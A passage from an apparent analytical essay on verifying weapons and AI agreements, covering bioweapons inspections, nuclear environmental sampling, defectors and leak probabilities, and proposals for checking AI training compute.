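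After the 1991 war, Iraq made a bacterial pesticide at Al Hakam and developed the ability to dry material there into particles too small for an efficient pesticide. The Iraq Survey Group never received a good explanation for this. It judged that the work had improved Iraq's ability to dry anthrax on a large scale, even if Iraq made none at the time. The particle size is a stronger clue than an odd building because it concerns the product, but it would be a weaker clue in a factory that makes inhaled medicines, which also need fine powders.

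Companies and defence laboratories keep secrets for ordinary reasons, so secrecy is most suspicious when the stated work gives no reason for it. The Iraq Survey Group identified a clandestine laboratory inside Baghdad's public health laboratory. An employee said Iraq's intelligence service had run it for several years. Before an inspection in 1998, someone moved secret documents from the clandestine laboratory to the director's house, and in December 2002 its operators removed all the equipment and papers. The discovery was suspicious, but it did not show what work the laboratory had done.

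The claim that Al Hakam made animal feed was discredited partly because the plant made no commercial sense. A government defence laboratory has no customers anyway, so a lack of commercial logic there isn't suspicious. Such clues are therefore most useful for detecting weapons factories disguised as businesses, and least useful for small research projects that governments call defensive.

### Why the biological treaty has no inspectors

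In 1991 the treaty's members asked a group of government experts, called VEREX, to study the technical side of verification. In 1992 and 1993 the group assessed 21 measures, including satellite images, surveys of publications, interviews, sampling and permanent monitoring. It concluded that no single measure could reliably distinguish banned work from permitted work, but that some combinations could increase confidence that members were complying.

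Several governments also held trial inspections. Canada and the Netherlands held one at a vaccine plant. Britain ran a series, and its officials concluded that inspectors could do useful work without learning a company's secrets. But the host sites weren't hiding weapons work, so the trials were better evidence about disruption and confidentiality than about whether inspectors could catch a cheat.

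Negotiations on a binding protocol began in 1995. The draft would have required members to declare certain sites and accept visits to them, and would have allowed investigations of suspected breaches. American drug companies feared for their trade secrets. A company's most valuable secret might be a microbe it has bred to make a drug, and a visitor who took a few living cells could grow more. Companies also worried that an inspection might damage their reputation even if it found nothing.

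In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would put business secrets and national security at risk. Supporters, including many European governments, thought that declarations and visits would make cheating riskier and harder, even if visits did not catch every violation, because a state would have to keep a false account consistent for years.

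In January 1991 British and American experts toured four Soviet Biopreparat institutes. At Obolensk they saw large chambers for testing microbes in the air. Ken Alibek later wrote that at the Leningrad institute they noticed a milling machine, which their hosts said was for grinding salt. The visitors left convinced that the Soviet Union had an offensive programme, but they could not prove it, and the Soviet government denied it. They also had the defector Vladimir Pasechnik's account to guide them, which inspectors on a routine visit would not have had.

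Some experts now go further than the American objection of 2001. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports a growing belief among specialists that true verification may be impossible, because an observer cannot immediately tell a covert weapons programme from legitimate research. This is a good argument against expecting proof of compliance, but a weaker one against inspections that only look for contradictions, which is how UNSCOM exposed Iraq.

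### The talks and the American AI proposal

The treaty's members returned to verification in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group has to agree by consensus. Its draft report would have the next review conference, in 2027, set up another group to discuss compliance and verification, but would not create inspectors.

Members dispute even the terms of that discussion. In February 2026 the United States wanted it to cover only Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require members to destroy any they have. Many other delegations wanted a wider scope, and some wanted to include Article X, on peaceful cooperation. Members also disagreed about the phrase "legally-binding". Some said no verification system could work without binding rules, while others thought voluntary measures could supplement a binding core.

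By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed on nearly all the points that the verification discussions might cover, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). They had accepted 93.5% of the whole draft, either formally or in informal talks, but none of it binds any member unless all members accept the complete text. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also describes deep disagreement over controls on transfers of biological materials and technology. The group has one session left to resolve these issues, due on 7–11 December 2026.

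The United States itself unexpectedly raised verification in September 2025, when President Trump promised the UN General Assembly "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea "brilliant". But the United States submitted no working paper to the treaty talks that December. It held a lunchtime event instead, and the flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as the first question.

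At the event, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested using AI to help governments complete their voluntary reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen DNA orders. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) reports that DiNanno mentioned verification only at the end, without connecting it to AI, and concludes that the proposal has no concrete content.

AI might still help inspectors. The Georgetown Security Studies Review points out that it could analyse data much faster than people can. It could, for example, compare a factory's purchases with those of thousands of similar businesses and find a mismatch like Iraq's growth media. But faster analysis cannot distinguish between two projects that produce the same data, and the treaty gives nobody the right to collect data inside a suspect laboratory. Fluegel reports that experts disagree about how useful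 AI would be, but that none expects it to solve verification by itself.

### What the chips are computing

A data centre full of AI chips could be training a banned model, training a permitted one, answering customers' questions or simulating the climate. The table lists the usual differences between these kinds of work and Bitcoin mining. An operator could disguise some of these differences.

| Work | From outside | Power use over time | With access to the chips |
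|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining | Large, steady load, often in simple buildings | Nearly flat, except when miners switch off to save money | Specialised chips that cannot train AI models |
| Scientific computing | Much like AI training | May rise and fall as chips work in step | Often 64-bit arithmetic |
| Running AI models for cloud customers | Much like AI training | Often follows customers' demand | Many separate jobs, with fixed model weights |
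| AI training | Large load, with powerful cooling | Often rises and falls in step for weeks | Mostly 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic, with changing weights |

Bitcoin mining is the easiest to rule out, because an inspector only has to identify the machines. Scientific computing is harder to rule out, since it can use the same chips as AI. But many simulations need more precision than AI training does, so they use more bits to store each number. An H100 can do about 15 times as many 16-bit operations a second as 64-bit ones, so a record of the arithmetic it performed would be a useful clue.

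AI training is harder to identify with a power meter. Chips running a simulation may compute in step and then exchange results, as chips training AI do, so a weather forecast could look like AI training. Some training could also go undetected. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task, which is much the same work as answering customers' questions, and the developer adjusts the model's weights according to how well the attempts did.

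Inspectors cannot use power consumption to distinguish two training runs of the same size and design when one uses ordinary text and the other uses data on dangerous viruses. If an agreement limits only the total computation, inspectors can try to measure that. If the agreement bans certain capabilities, they have to examine the data or test the finished model, because the two runs look the same from outside.

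*Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that, whatever the rule, much of the problem is identifying the models, data and code that the chips used, so that inspectors can test them. With that access, AI training becomes more like enrichment, because inspectors can examine a product. But the tests are much less exact than a gamma-ray count. The paper accepts that a dangerous model could pass if the negotiators had chosen the wrong test.

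Inspectors would also need to know that the owner had declared all the work. Under one proposal, the owner would save copies of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors would rerun a few randomly chosen stretches of the training on computers both sides trusted and check that the results nearly matched. They would also use power sensors to help estimate the cluster's total computation, which should match the total for the declared work.

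The estimate would have to be very accurate. Suppose that 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, ran for 100 days. At full speed they would do 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations, but training never reaches full speed. If inspectors knew only that the chips had averaged between 35% and 45% of full speed, their estimate would range from 3.0 to 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations. The difference of about 0.9 × 10²⁵ is more than twice the estimated computation used to train DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the Chinese model from September 2025. As with plutonium accounts at a large plant, a small percentage error could hide a dangerous amount.

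*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists better estimates of this kind among the unsolved research problems, along with detecting code and data that an owner has designed to make the repeated runs misleading. The owner would also want to keep its models and data secret, as drug companies wanted to protect their microbes. The trusted computers could in principle check the files and report only whether they complied, so inspectors would not have to see them. Drug companies had no equivalent way to let inspectors test a living strain without risking its theft. But both sides would have to trust the computers, and engineers have yet to build and test many of the parts needed.

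## Detecting traces in air, dust and water

People hiding a weapons project can remove equipment and rehearse a cover story before inspectors arrive, but they cannot easily remove all the dust. According to the IAEA, nuclear inspectors began to use this in the 1990s at a bombed site in Iraq, where they could not collect samples in the usual way and wiped the damaged equipment with cotton towels instead. The method works because every process, however leak-tight, releases small amounts of material, according to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

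### From a cotton cloth to an isotope ratio

*Detecting Nuclear Material Smaller Than a Pin* (Wagman, 2022) describes how inspectors collect dust samples and laboratories test them. Inspectors first swipe their own clothing, so that the laboratory can allow for any particles they brought with them. They work in pairs, with one handling the used cloths and the other the clean equipment. Each cloth is a 10-centimetre square of cotton that picks up millions of dust particles from a surface. The laboratory relabels the cloths to hide where they came from and screens them for radioactive material. At least two laboratories then analyse them in detail.

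One method, bulk analysis, dissolves the whole cloth and measures the average mixture of isotopes on it. This takes three to four weeks and detects extremely small amounts, but an average can hide a rare particle. Suppose a cloth holds 999 grains of natural uranium and one grain of the same size enriched to 90%. The average would be 0.80% uranium-235, barely above the natural 0.71%.

Particle analysis, which usually takes a few days, would identify a grain that differs from the rest. An instrument knocks atoms off a single particle with a beam of ions and sorts them by mass. Even a trillionth of a gram of natural uranium has enough atoms to count, about 2.5 billion, of which 18 million are uranium-235. The result can also indicate whether the uranium has been in a reactor, how it was processed and how old it is, according to the IAEA's *How Environmental Sampling Helps Verify the Peaceful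 Use of Nuclear*. Uranium-236, for example, forms in reactors but hardly exists in nature.

### The particles in Iran

Between March and June 2003, inspectors took samples at Iran's pilot enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran had not yet put any uranium into the plant and said it had never enriched any. The samples contained particles of highly enriched uranium, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003). Iran concluded that the particles must have arrived on imported centrifuge parts. This conflicted with its earlier description of the programme as its own work, based on published information and computer models.

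Inspectors also wanted samples from the Kalaye Electric Company's workshop in Tehran. Iran refused in July. By the time it agreed in August, it had altered the building considerably. The samples still contained highly enriched and low-enriched particles, which did not match the uranium Iran had declared. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas.

Iran's explanation for the highly enriched particles held up better. In 2005 Pakistan, where the parts had come from, let the agency examine centrifuge components of the same kind. The agency concluded that the results tended to support a foreign origin for most of the highly enriched uranium. The particles therefore exposed a foreign supply network and helped expose secret tests, but they were not evidence that Iran had made bomb material.

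A later case began in September 2018, when Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, publicly accused Iran of keeping nuclear material in a warehouse at Turquzabad, on the edge of Tehran. Iran denied it. When inspectors took samples there in February 2019, containers had already been removed, but the dust contained particles of processed natural uranium. A few other particles resembled those that the agency had earlier linked to imported centrifuge parts. In 2025 the agency concluded that Iran had stored nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment there from 2009 to 2018, but it did not know where the items had gone.

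Particles are also poor evidence of how much uranium was enriched. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, inspectors found particles enriched to as much as 83.7% at Fordow, a declared plant, in January 2023, and Iran told the agency that "unintended fluctuations" might have caused them. Such particles show that some uranium reached that level, but not whether the plant made a few grams or several kilograms.

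### Uranium in the open air

Swipe sampling requires access to a suspect building. To find an unknown building, monitors would have to detect its releases in the air many kilometres away, but a well-run centrifuge plant releases almost nothing because its pipes run below atmospheric pressure. Some gas escapes when workers connect and disconnect the uranium cylinders, but the ventilation system can filter out at least 99.97% of fine particles.

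Kemp (2008), in *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols Produced by UF6 Released*, suggested looking instead for conversion plants, which make the uranium gas, uranium hexafluoride, that centrifuges need. Their pipes run above atmospheric pressure, so leaks go outwards. Detecting uranium alone would not help, because ordinary dust contains it in the same natural mixture of isotopes. But the escaping gas reacts with moisture to form uranyl fluoride, a compound that does not occur in nature:

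UF₆ + 2H₂O → UO₂F₂ + 4HF

Kemp modelled a small plant leaking about 10 grams a day in Texas weather. At 200 to 300 kilometres, uranyl fluoride made up about one part in a billion of the dust in city air. Several laboratory methods are sensitive enough, but Kemp could not identify one that would certainly work for this compound. Desert air can hold ten times as much dust, which would dilute the compound tenfold.

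The estimate also relied on a leak rate from one American plant of the 1960s. *Source Terms for Routine UF6 Emissions* (Kemp, 2010) compiles measurements from newer plants, which leaked far less. The last column applies each rate to the textbook bomb, which takes about 5.5 tonnes of natural uranium and 4,820 SWU.

| Plant | Uranium released | Release for one bomb's worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s American conversion plant | 240 g per tonne | 1,300 g |
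| Metropolis, United States (conversion) | 16.45 g per tonne | 90 g |
| Port Hope, Canada (conversion) | 3.65 g per tonne | 20 g |
| Pierrelatte, France (last conversion step only) | 0.11 g per tonne | 0.6 g |
| Capenhurst, Britain (centrifuges) | 0.015 g per 1,000 SWU | 0.07 g |

If the modelled plant leaked at Port Hope's rate, a laboratory would have to find one part in 66 billion to detect it at the same distance. It therefore seems optimistic to expect detection at hundreds of kilometres unless the secret plant leaks as much as the 1960s plant. It might, because an inexperienced team could build a poor plant, and Kemp warns against generalising from the single centrifuge site.

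The Capenhurst figure also helps explain why swipes work so well at close range. If 0.07 grams of uranium settled as grains a thousandth of a millimetre across, there would be more than ten billion of them. Inspectors need to collect only one grain, but they have to be in the right building to do it.

### Krypton-85 from plutonium

Plants that extract plutonium should be easier to detect because they release krypton-85. This gas builds up in reactor fuel and escapes when workers cut the fuel open and dissolve it. Krypton hardly reacts with anything, so ordinary filters do not stop it and rain does not wash it out. An operator could freeze it out of the exhaust, but Schoeppner (2018), in *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing*, knows of no plant that does this routinely. The equipment is expensive and can accumulate explosive ozone.

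Britain and the United States used the gas krypton-85 during the early Cold War to estimate how much plutonium the Soviet Union had made. British Canberra aircraft flew over Soviet territory and pumped air samples into bottles in their bomb bays. In the 1980s, independent American scientists made a similar estimate from published measurements of the gas in the atmosphere. They subtracted what American plants had released, corrected for radioactive decay, and attributed most of the rest to the Soviet Union. Their estimate gave a national total but did not locate any plants.

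Krypton-85 left in the air by earlier plants makes a small plutonium separation plant harder to locate today. Half of the gas decays every 10.8 years. Schöppner, Walker and Glaser (2015) put the background at about 1.5 becquerels, or radioactive decays per second, in each cubic metre of northern air, and 1.3 in southern air. Measurements around the former German plant at Karlsruhe indicate that a monitor 5 kilometres away could detect the separation of 40 grams of plutonium a week against this background, but at 130 kilometres it would take 1,000 grams. The smallest detectable amount also depends on local winds, and was 6,300 grams at 60 kilometres from Japan's Tokai plant.

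Schoeppner also gives the average area over which the gas would be detectable if a plant released it daily.

| Plutonium separated | Time to make 8 kg | Area today | Area 30 years after all declared releases stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 g a day | 1 year | 850 km² | 18,000 km² |
| 270 g a day | 1 month | 23,000 km² | 275,000 km² |
| 1,100 g a day | 1 week | 120,000 km² | 1,200,000 km² |

The fastest plant could fit inside a converted dairy or winery and look ordinary from above, but its gas would cover an area the size of North Korea. Gas from the slowest plant would cover less than a hundredth of that area, though the plant would take a year to make enough material for a bomb, which would give monitors more time.

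Fixed monitoring stations would have to stand about 300 kilometres apart. A region of 10 million square kilometres, roughly the size of China, would need about 110 of them. Stations in the worldwide network for detecting nuclear tests cost $1–2 million each, so 110 would cost $110–220 million to build, plus $11–22 million a year to run. An operator could also use weather forecasts to release the gas when the wind was blowing away from the stations.

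Aircraft could instead take air samples at random places. If the gas covers an area a within a region A, the number of samples needed for a chance P of at least one detection is:

n = ln(1 − P)/ln(1 − a/A)

For the middle row of the table and a 90% chance of detection, this gives 1,000 samples, or 33 a day for a month. Schoeppner estimates about 50 a day where known plants cause moderate swings in the background, and 150 a day for the slowest plant. A standard instrument can measure two to six samples a day, so 50 a day would require 9 to 25 instruments. Leaving out deserts and mountains without roads or power would reduce the number of samples. North Korea is small enough to need only two or three samples a day, but somebody would have to fly over it to collect them.

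A search of Europe would be close to impossible because France still extracts plutonium commercially at La Hague, and the krypton-85 released there would mask that from a small secret plant. Ending such work worldwide would cut the number of samples needed by about 60% after ten years and 90% after thirty. Krypton-85 would still not reveal enrichment, since a centrifuge plant fed with natural uranium produces none.

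### Why microbes make weaker evidence

Inspectors looking for biological weapons can also swipe surfaces, but a positive result is weaker evidence than in a nuclear inspection. The bacteria that cause anthrax live in soil in many countries, whereas highly enriched uranium does not occur naturally.

A negative result also means less for a biological project than for a nuclear one, because an owner can destroy microbes but has no comparable way to turn enriched uranium back into natural uranium. Iraq told inspectors in August 1991 that it had killed its stocks at Salman Pak with pressurised steam the previous autumn, according to *Iraqi CBW Armament and the UN Special Commission* (1991). It had also crushed the chamber in which it tested airborne toxin and dumped the remains outside Baghdad.

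Many microbes also die within hours or days in sunlight or dry air. Anthrax spores, however, can last for decades. In 1988 the Soviet military soaked tonnes of anthrax in bleach and buried it on Vozrozhdeniye Island, and American scientists who later sampled the burial pits found living spores. DNA can outlast the microbe it came from, but heat and bleach break it down.

Inspectors also have to know what to look for. The usual DNA test copies a short stretch of genetic code chosen in advance, so it would miss an unexpected organism. Sequencing all the DNA in a sample avoids this problem, but most of that DNA will come from harmless bacteria, many of them unknown to science. This makes the results harder to interpret than those of a uranium test, where the analyst has to compare only a few isotopes.

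### Sverdlovsk, 1979

The clearest trace of the best-documented release from a biological weapons site was the illness it caused. In early April 1979, residents of Sverdlovsk, a Soviet industrial city now called Yekaterinburg, began to fall ill with anthrax. At least 66 died over about six weeks. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. The United States suspected that the anthrax came from Compound 19, a military microbiology site in the city, and raised the matter publicly in 1980.

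Without access to the city, outsiders could not settle the dispute. Cattle in the region sometimes got anthrax, and people can catch it by eating infected meat. When Soviet doctors presented the meat explanation to American scientists in 1988, some found it plausible, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson.

Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples and notes from the autopsies. In a 1993 study of 42 victims, they reported severe damage to the lymph nodes in the chest, which indicated that the victims had breathed in the spores. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, had said in May 1992 that the military was responsible, but he published no proof.

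Meselson led a team to the city in 1992 and again in 1993. The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin interviewed victims' families to find out where each person had lived and worked, and the team mapped these places. Most victims had been living or working in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Beyond the city, sheep and cows had died of anthrax in villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

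Weather records dated the exposure to Monday 2 April. Several of the patients were military reservists whose course inside the strip had started that day, so they had probably not been exposed earlier. The wind that day blew from the north along the strip, and the first patients fell ill two days later. Contaminated meat would have caused illness wherever people bought it, and was very unlikely to produce a pattern of cases that matched one day's wind.

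The team estimated in *Science* in 1994 that the cloud contained between a few milligrams and about a gram of spores, though some earlier American estimates had been in kilograms. Biopreparat's Ken Alibek, who was not there, later wrote that workers had removed a clogged air filter and that the next shift had started the machinery without replacing it. In 2016 geneticists published the strain's genome, recovered from the pathologists' samples, and found no sign of genetic engineering.

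The map is strong evidence of where the spores came from, but it took 15 years and a change of government to produce. It also depended on an accident, since with a working filter the same production could have continued without making anyone outside ill. The outbreak revealed nothing about Biopreparat's civilian institutes.

### Sequencing sewage and air

Health agencies can now detect some outbreaks without waiting for patients to see a doctor. Infected people shed viruses into sewage, often before they feel ill. In 2013 Israeli laboratories found wild poliovirus in sewage in the south of the country, although doctors had seen no paralysed patients.

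Sequencing can detect a virus that nobody knew to test for, whereas a polio test finds only polio. SecureBio's Nucleic Acid Observatory looks for genetic sequences that become steadily more common in sewage, as a spreading virus would. Small outbreaks are hard to detect because sewage dilutes the virus's genetic material. If a new virus contributed one fragment in 100 million, a laboratory that read a billion fragments would expect to find about ten. Earlier in the outbreak, with a hundredth as many people infected, it would probably find none.

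Dilution also hides a laboratory's waste, because its drain joins the sewage of a whole city. If staff sterilise the waste, there may be nothing left to find. Sampling the drain of one building would work better, but monitors would first have to suspect that building. Sequencing can also reveal signs of genetic engineering, though ordinary research and gene therapy use engineered viruses too.

Since 2003, American cities have had air samplers that test for selected pathogens, but these have a record of false alarms. The samplers test outside air, and a laboratory with good filters releases very few pathogens into it. Sewage and air monitoring could therefore give early warning of an attack or an accident, but would seldom reveal the preparations. The main exception is when a worker catches the disease and spreads it.

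### Heat from AI chips

Heat is the only release from AI training comparable to a uranium particle. It is harder to conceal than dust in one respect, because no filter can stop it. The amount of heat also indicates the scale of the work, which a particle does not.

But heat is the same whatever produces it. A chip training a banned model warms the air just as a bakery oven does, whereas a particle of enriched uranium has very few innocent explanations. The sun also creates a large background of heat. At midday it delivers about a kilowatt to each square metre of ground, so a 10-megawatt cluster gives off as much heat as the sun delivers to one hectare, and a 100-chip cluster gives off as much as the sun delivers to 100 square metres of roof.

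Uranium particles remained at Turquzabad after the containers had gone, but the heat from a data centre disappears soon after the machines stop. If inspectors arrived a week after the owner had removed the chips, they might find heavy wiring and cooling pipes that suggest how much computing the building could hold, but swiping the empty racks would not reveal what the chips had computed.

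## People as evidence: publications, recruitment and defectors

An owner can remove the chips or centrifuges from a building, but the people who worked there still know what they did. Some have told journalists or foreign governments. Others revealed a project unintentionally when outsiders noticed they had stopped publishing or moved abroad.

### Flerov's letter to Stalin

In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov and a colleague discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split by themselves. Germany's invasion in 1941 halted Soviet nuclear research, and Flerov went to train as an air force engineer, but he still searched foreign journals for work on fission, the splitting of atoms. According to the Linda Hall Library, an American science library, he found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on it for two years. He concluded that the three countries were working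 on bombs.

Flerov first wrote to Igor Kurchatov, his former supervisor, enclosing pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. Kurchatov did not reply, so in April 1942 Flerov wrote to Stalin.

It was a good inference because physicists had published nearly 100 papers on fission in the year after its discovery. If papers appear at random at an average rate of m a year, the chance of a year with none is e^(−m), which for m = 100 is effectively zero. The gap may have been shorter than Flerov thought. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) dates the disappearance of papers to the end of 1940, but even 16 months of silence could not have been chance. Foreign physicists had also ignored Flerov's own discovery. Igor Golovin, a colleague of Kurchatov's, later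 called the lack of any American response one of the things that convinced the Soviets (quoted by JF Ptak Science Books).

Even if the silence was not due to chance, it could have had a cause other than a bomb project. American scientists had agreed to "voluntary censorship" of all their publications, and TIME reported that the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, had shrunk from two issues a month to one. Fission was therefore not the only subject affected. Physics Today's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) describes how some physicists had tried to keep chain reactions secret since the spring of 1939, well before any government had a large bomb project. In Germany the silence did hide a uranium project, but the project had not got very far by the end of the war. Soviet physicists had dropped nuclear research for other war work, so a foreigner who applied Flerov's argument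 to Soviet journals in early 1942 could have inferred a Soviet bomb project that did not yet exist.

Stalin had better evidence than the missing papers. In September 1941, a spy in London confirmed that Britain had decided to build a bomb, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). Soviet intelligence also obtained the Maud Report, in which British scientists told their government a bomb was feasible. Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, worried that the British had planted these documents. Flerov's evidence would have been much harder to fake, but nobody knows whether Stalin saw his letter. The letter probably would not have been enough by itself, according to a New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb. The Soviet government ordered uranium research to resume in September 1942.

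### Missing scientists

Recruitment can reveal a project earlier than publications do. The CIA's *On Soviet Nuclear Scent* reports that four days after the Hiroshima bombing, American intelligence heard from London that the German physicist Gustav Hertz had flown to Moscow about four weeks earlier. Hertz had invented the gaseous diffusion method of separating isotopes. The chemist Adolf Thiessen and 18 colleagues were waiting in a Soviet camp to follow Hertz. Neither Hertz nor Thiessen had worked directly on the German bomb project, but both could persuade other scientists to join them.

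Hertz left before Stalin ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, so his move was an early clue, but it did not show how fast the work would go. American analysts later thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

One scientist's silence is much weaker evidence of a secret project than a whole field's. Someone who publishes two papers a year on average has a 14% chance of publishing none in a given year, so among 10,000 such scientists, about 1,350 would publish nothing that year by chance. For ten colleagues who normally publish separately, the chance of all ten publishing nothing in the same year is about 1 in 500 million. But they might have stopped because they lost their funding or joined a company that does not publish.

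Joint papers can show where a country is getting its expertise. In 2018, Joshua Pollack and Scott LaFoy of the Middlebury Institute looked for papers that North Korean scientists had written with foreigners, and judged that at least 100 had possible military uses. Their findings help in deciding which collaborations to question, but the open publications they studied could not show whether anyone had used the knowledge in a weapon. Few secret projects are known, so the error rate of such methods is hard to measure.

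### Five disclosures

Insiders have rarely revealed a programme that nobody suspected. In the five cases below, governments already knew of the site or had suspicions about the programme, and the informants mostly told them its purpose or scale.

Mordechai Vanunu was a technician at Israel's nuclear centre at Dimona. The *Sunday Times* of London published his account in October 1986, with some of the roughly 60 photographs he had taken inside. The reactor at Dimona had been public knowledge since 1960, and the CIA had concluded by 1974 that Israel had made bombs. Vanunu added a detailed description of the underground plant that extracted plutonium, which American visitors had not seen when they toured Dimona in the 1960s. He said the plant produced about 40 kilograms of plutonium a year, which suggested an arsenal of 100 to 200 bombs, far more than most outsiders had assumed.

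The newspaper had the story checked by two nuclear physicists, including Theodore Taylor, who had designed American bombs. The photographs are strong evidence that the plant existed, but Vanunu's production figure of 40 kilograms of plutonium a year is less certain. A reactor makes roughly one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat, so producing that much would take about 110 megawatts, more than four times Dimona's stated power. Either Israel had enlarged the reactor or Vanunu's figure was too high. Most later estimates of the arsenal are around 90 bombs.

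When Vladimir Pasechnik defected in October 1989, Western governments already suspected the Soviet military sites but had missed Biopreparat. He revealed its purpose to British officials and told them that its scientists were engineering plague bacteria to resist antibiotics. The officials questioned him at length, and what experts saw on visits in January 1991 matched his account. The British kept the defection quiet, so the public did not learn of it for several years.

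Pasechnik had already exposed Biopreparat when Ken Alibek reached the United States in 1992, but Alibek knew much more about production because he had run the anthrax factory at Stepnogorsk. American officials could check his account of production after Kazakhstan let them into the factory in 1995. They found ten 20-cubic-metre fermenters, each more than ten times the size of the largest working one at Al Hakam. Alibek's second-hand claims are weaker. He suspected that Soviet forces had spread the disease tularaemia near Stalingrad in 1942, but other researchers think a natural outbreak is more likely.

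Hussein Kamel's flight to Jordan in August 1995 had its main effect before inspectors spoke to him, because Iraq feared what he would say. Iraq had already admitted making biological agents. Within two weeks of his flight, it also admitted putting them into weapons and led inspectors to a farm where boxes held hundreds of thousands of pages of weapons documents, which it blamed Kamel for hiding. UNSCOM could compare the papers with its own records and with the remains of destroyed bombs.

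When inspectors interviewed Kamel on 22 August, he also said that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons in 1991. In 2002, American officials cited his defection as a reason to distrust Iraq but left out that statement. Searches after the invasion suggest that he was broadly right. The same governments gave more weight to "Curveball", an Iraqi exile who invented a story about mobile germ laboratories.

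The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, said at a press conference in Washington in August 2002 that Iran was building a secret nuclear fuel plant at Natanz. American intelligence had reportedly been watching the construction already, so the disclosure was new mainly to the public. The Institute for Science and International Security found the site in commercial satellite images that December and concluded that it was for centrifuges. IAEA officials saw the centrifuges in February 2003. The group's record since then is mixed. In 2015 it announced another secret enrichment site, in Tehran, but independent analysts found no good evidence for it.

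### The chance that somebody talks

Suppose that each of n people independently has probability p of exposing a project in a given year. The chance that no one exposes it that year is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one person does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used three exposed secrets to estimate p, the chance that any one person reveals a secret in a given year. Edward Snowden exposed internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) after about six years. A researcher exposed the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials had left men with syphilis untreated, 25 years after it became clearly unethical. A scientist at the FBI exposed its unreliable forensic work after six years. Grimes assumed that each secret had a 50% chance of coming out within the time it took. This gave a p of about 4 in a million for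 both the NSA and Tuskegee cases, and 245 in a million for the FBI case.

| Value of p | 30 people, one year | 30 people, ten years | 30,000 people, one year | 30,000 people, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.09 in a million (NSA) | 0.012% | 0.12% | 11.5% | 71% |
| 245 in a million (FBI) | 0.73% | 7.1% | 99.9% | Nearly 100% |

The 11.5% in the table only restates Grimes's assumption of an even chance of exposure over six years, because he took the number of people in the NSA case to be the agency's entire staff of 30,000. The results for 30 people are more informative. Even with the higher value of p, a project of that size would probably stay secret for decades.

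Neither value is very reliable. Grimes acknowledges that far fewer than 30,000 people knew about the surveillance. If only 300 did, p would be about 409 in a million, and a project of 30 people would have a 1.2% chance of leaking each year. But Grimes used only secrets that came out, which tends to make p too high.

One reader of the paper, nmrqip (2016), pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that Grimes's curves for groups that shrink over time are impossible, because in them the chance that a secret has already come out falls over time. The journal's editor accepted this but noted that the results for groups of constant size, like those in the table, still hold. Another reader objected that three cases with such different results cannot support a general value of p.

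Biopreparat offers a rough test. It had up to about 30,000 staff and existed for 15 years before Pasechnik defected. The chance that nobody would leak in that time is 16% with the lower p and practically zero with the higher one. Soviet workers had strong reasons to fear talking, and many did not know what the organisation was for.

That points to the model's main weakness. The chance of a leak depends on how many people understand the purpose of the work, and managers can keep that number small by dividing the work into compartments. If only 300 of 30,000 workers know the purpose, the lower p gives a 0.12% chance of a leak each year. The others may still reveal that something secret is going on.

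People's decisions to talk also depend on one another. Suppose that half of all projects choose staff who never talk, and that staff in the other half are twice as likely to talk as the average. With the lower p, a project of 30,000 people would have a 46% chance of leaking over ten years, instead of 71%. Leaks may also happen around the same time, as when the collapse of the Soviet Union made it easier for several former weapons scientists to speak.

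### Watching AI researchers

Staff may be the best evidence of secret AI research, because the experiments can use so few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the new methods behind two leading models took fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size.

The number of people to watch is more manageable. Scher's estimates range from thousands, counting only technical staff at frontier AI companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer and everyone at AI chip companies. He considers tens of thousands reasonable. A single model needs far fewer people. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 had 31 authors, and DeepSeek's 2024 report on its V3 model named about 200. With the values of p above, a secret project of 200 people would have a 0.08% to 4.8% chance of leaking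 each year.

Governments could try to raise those odds by making it safer and more rewarding to talk. Scher proposes anonymous channels, asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and payments like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The commission gives people who report financial crimes 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that whistleblowers report privately on a narrow range of violations, to avoid exposing trade secrets.

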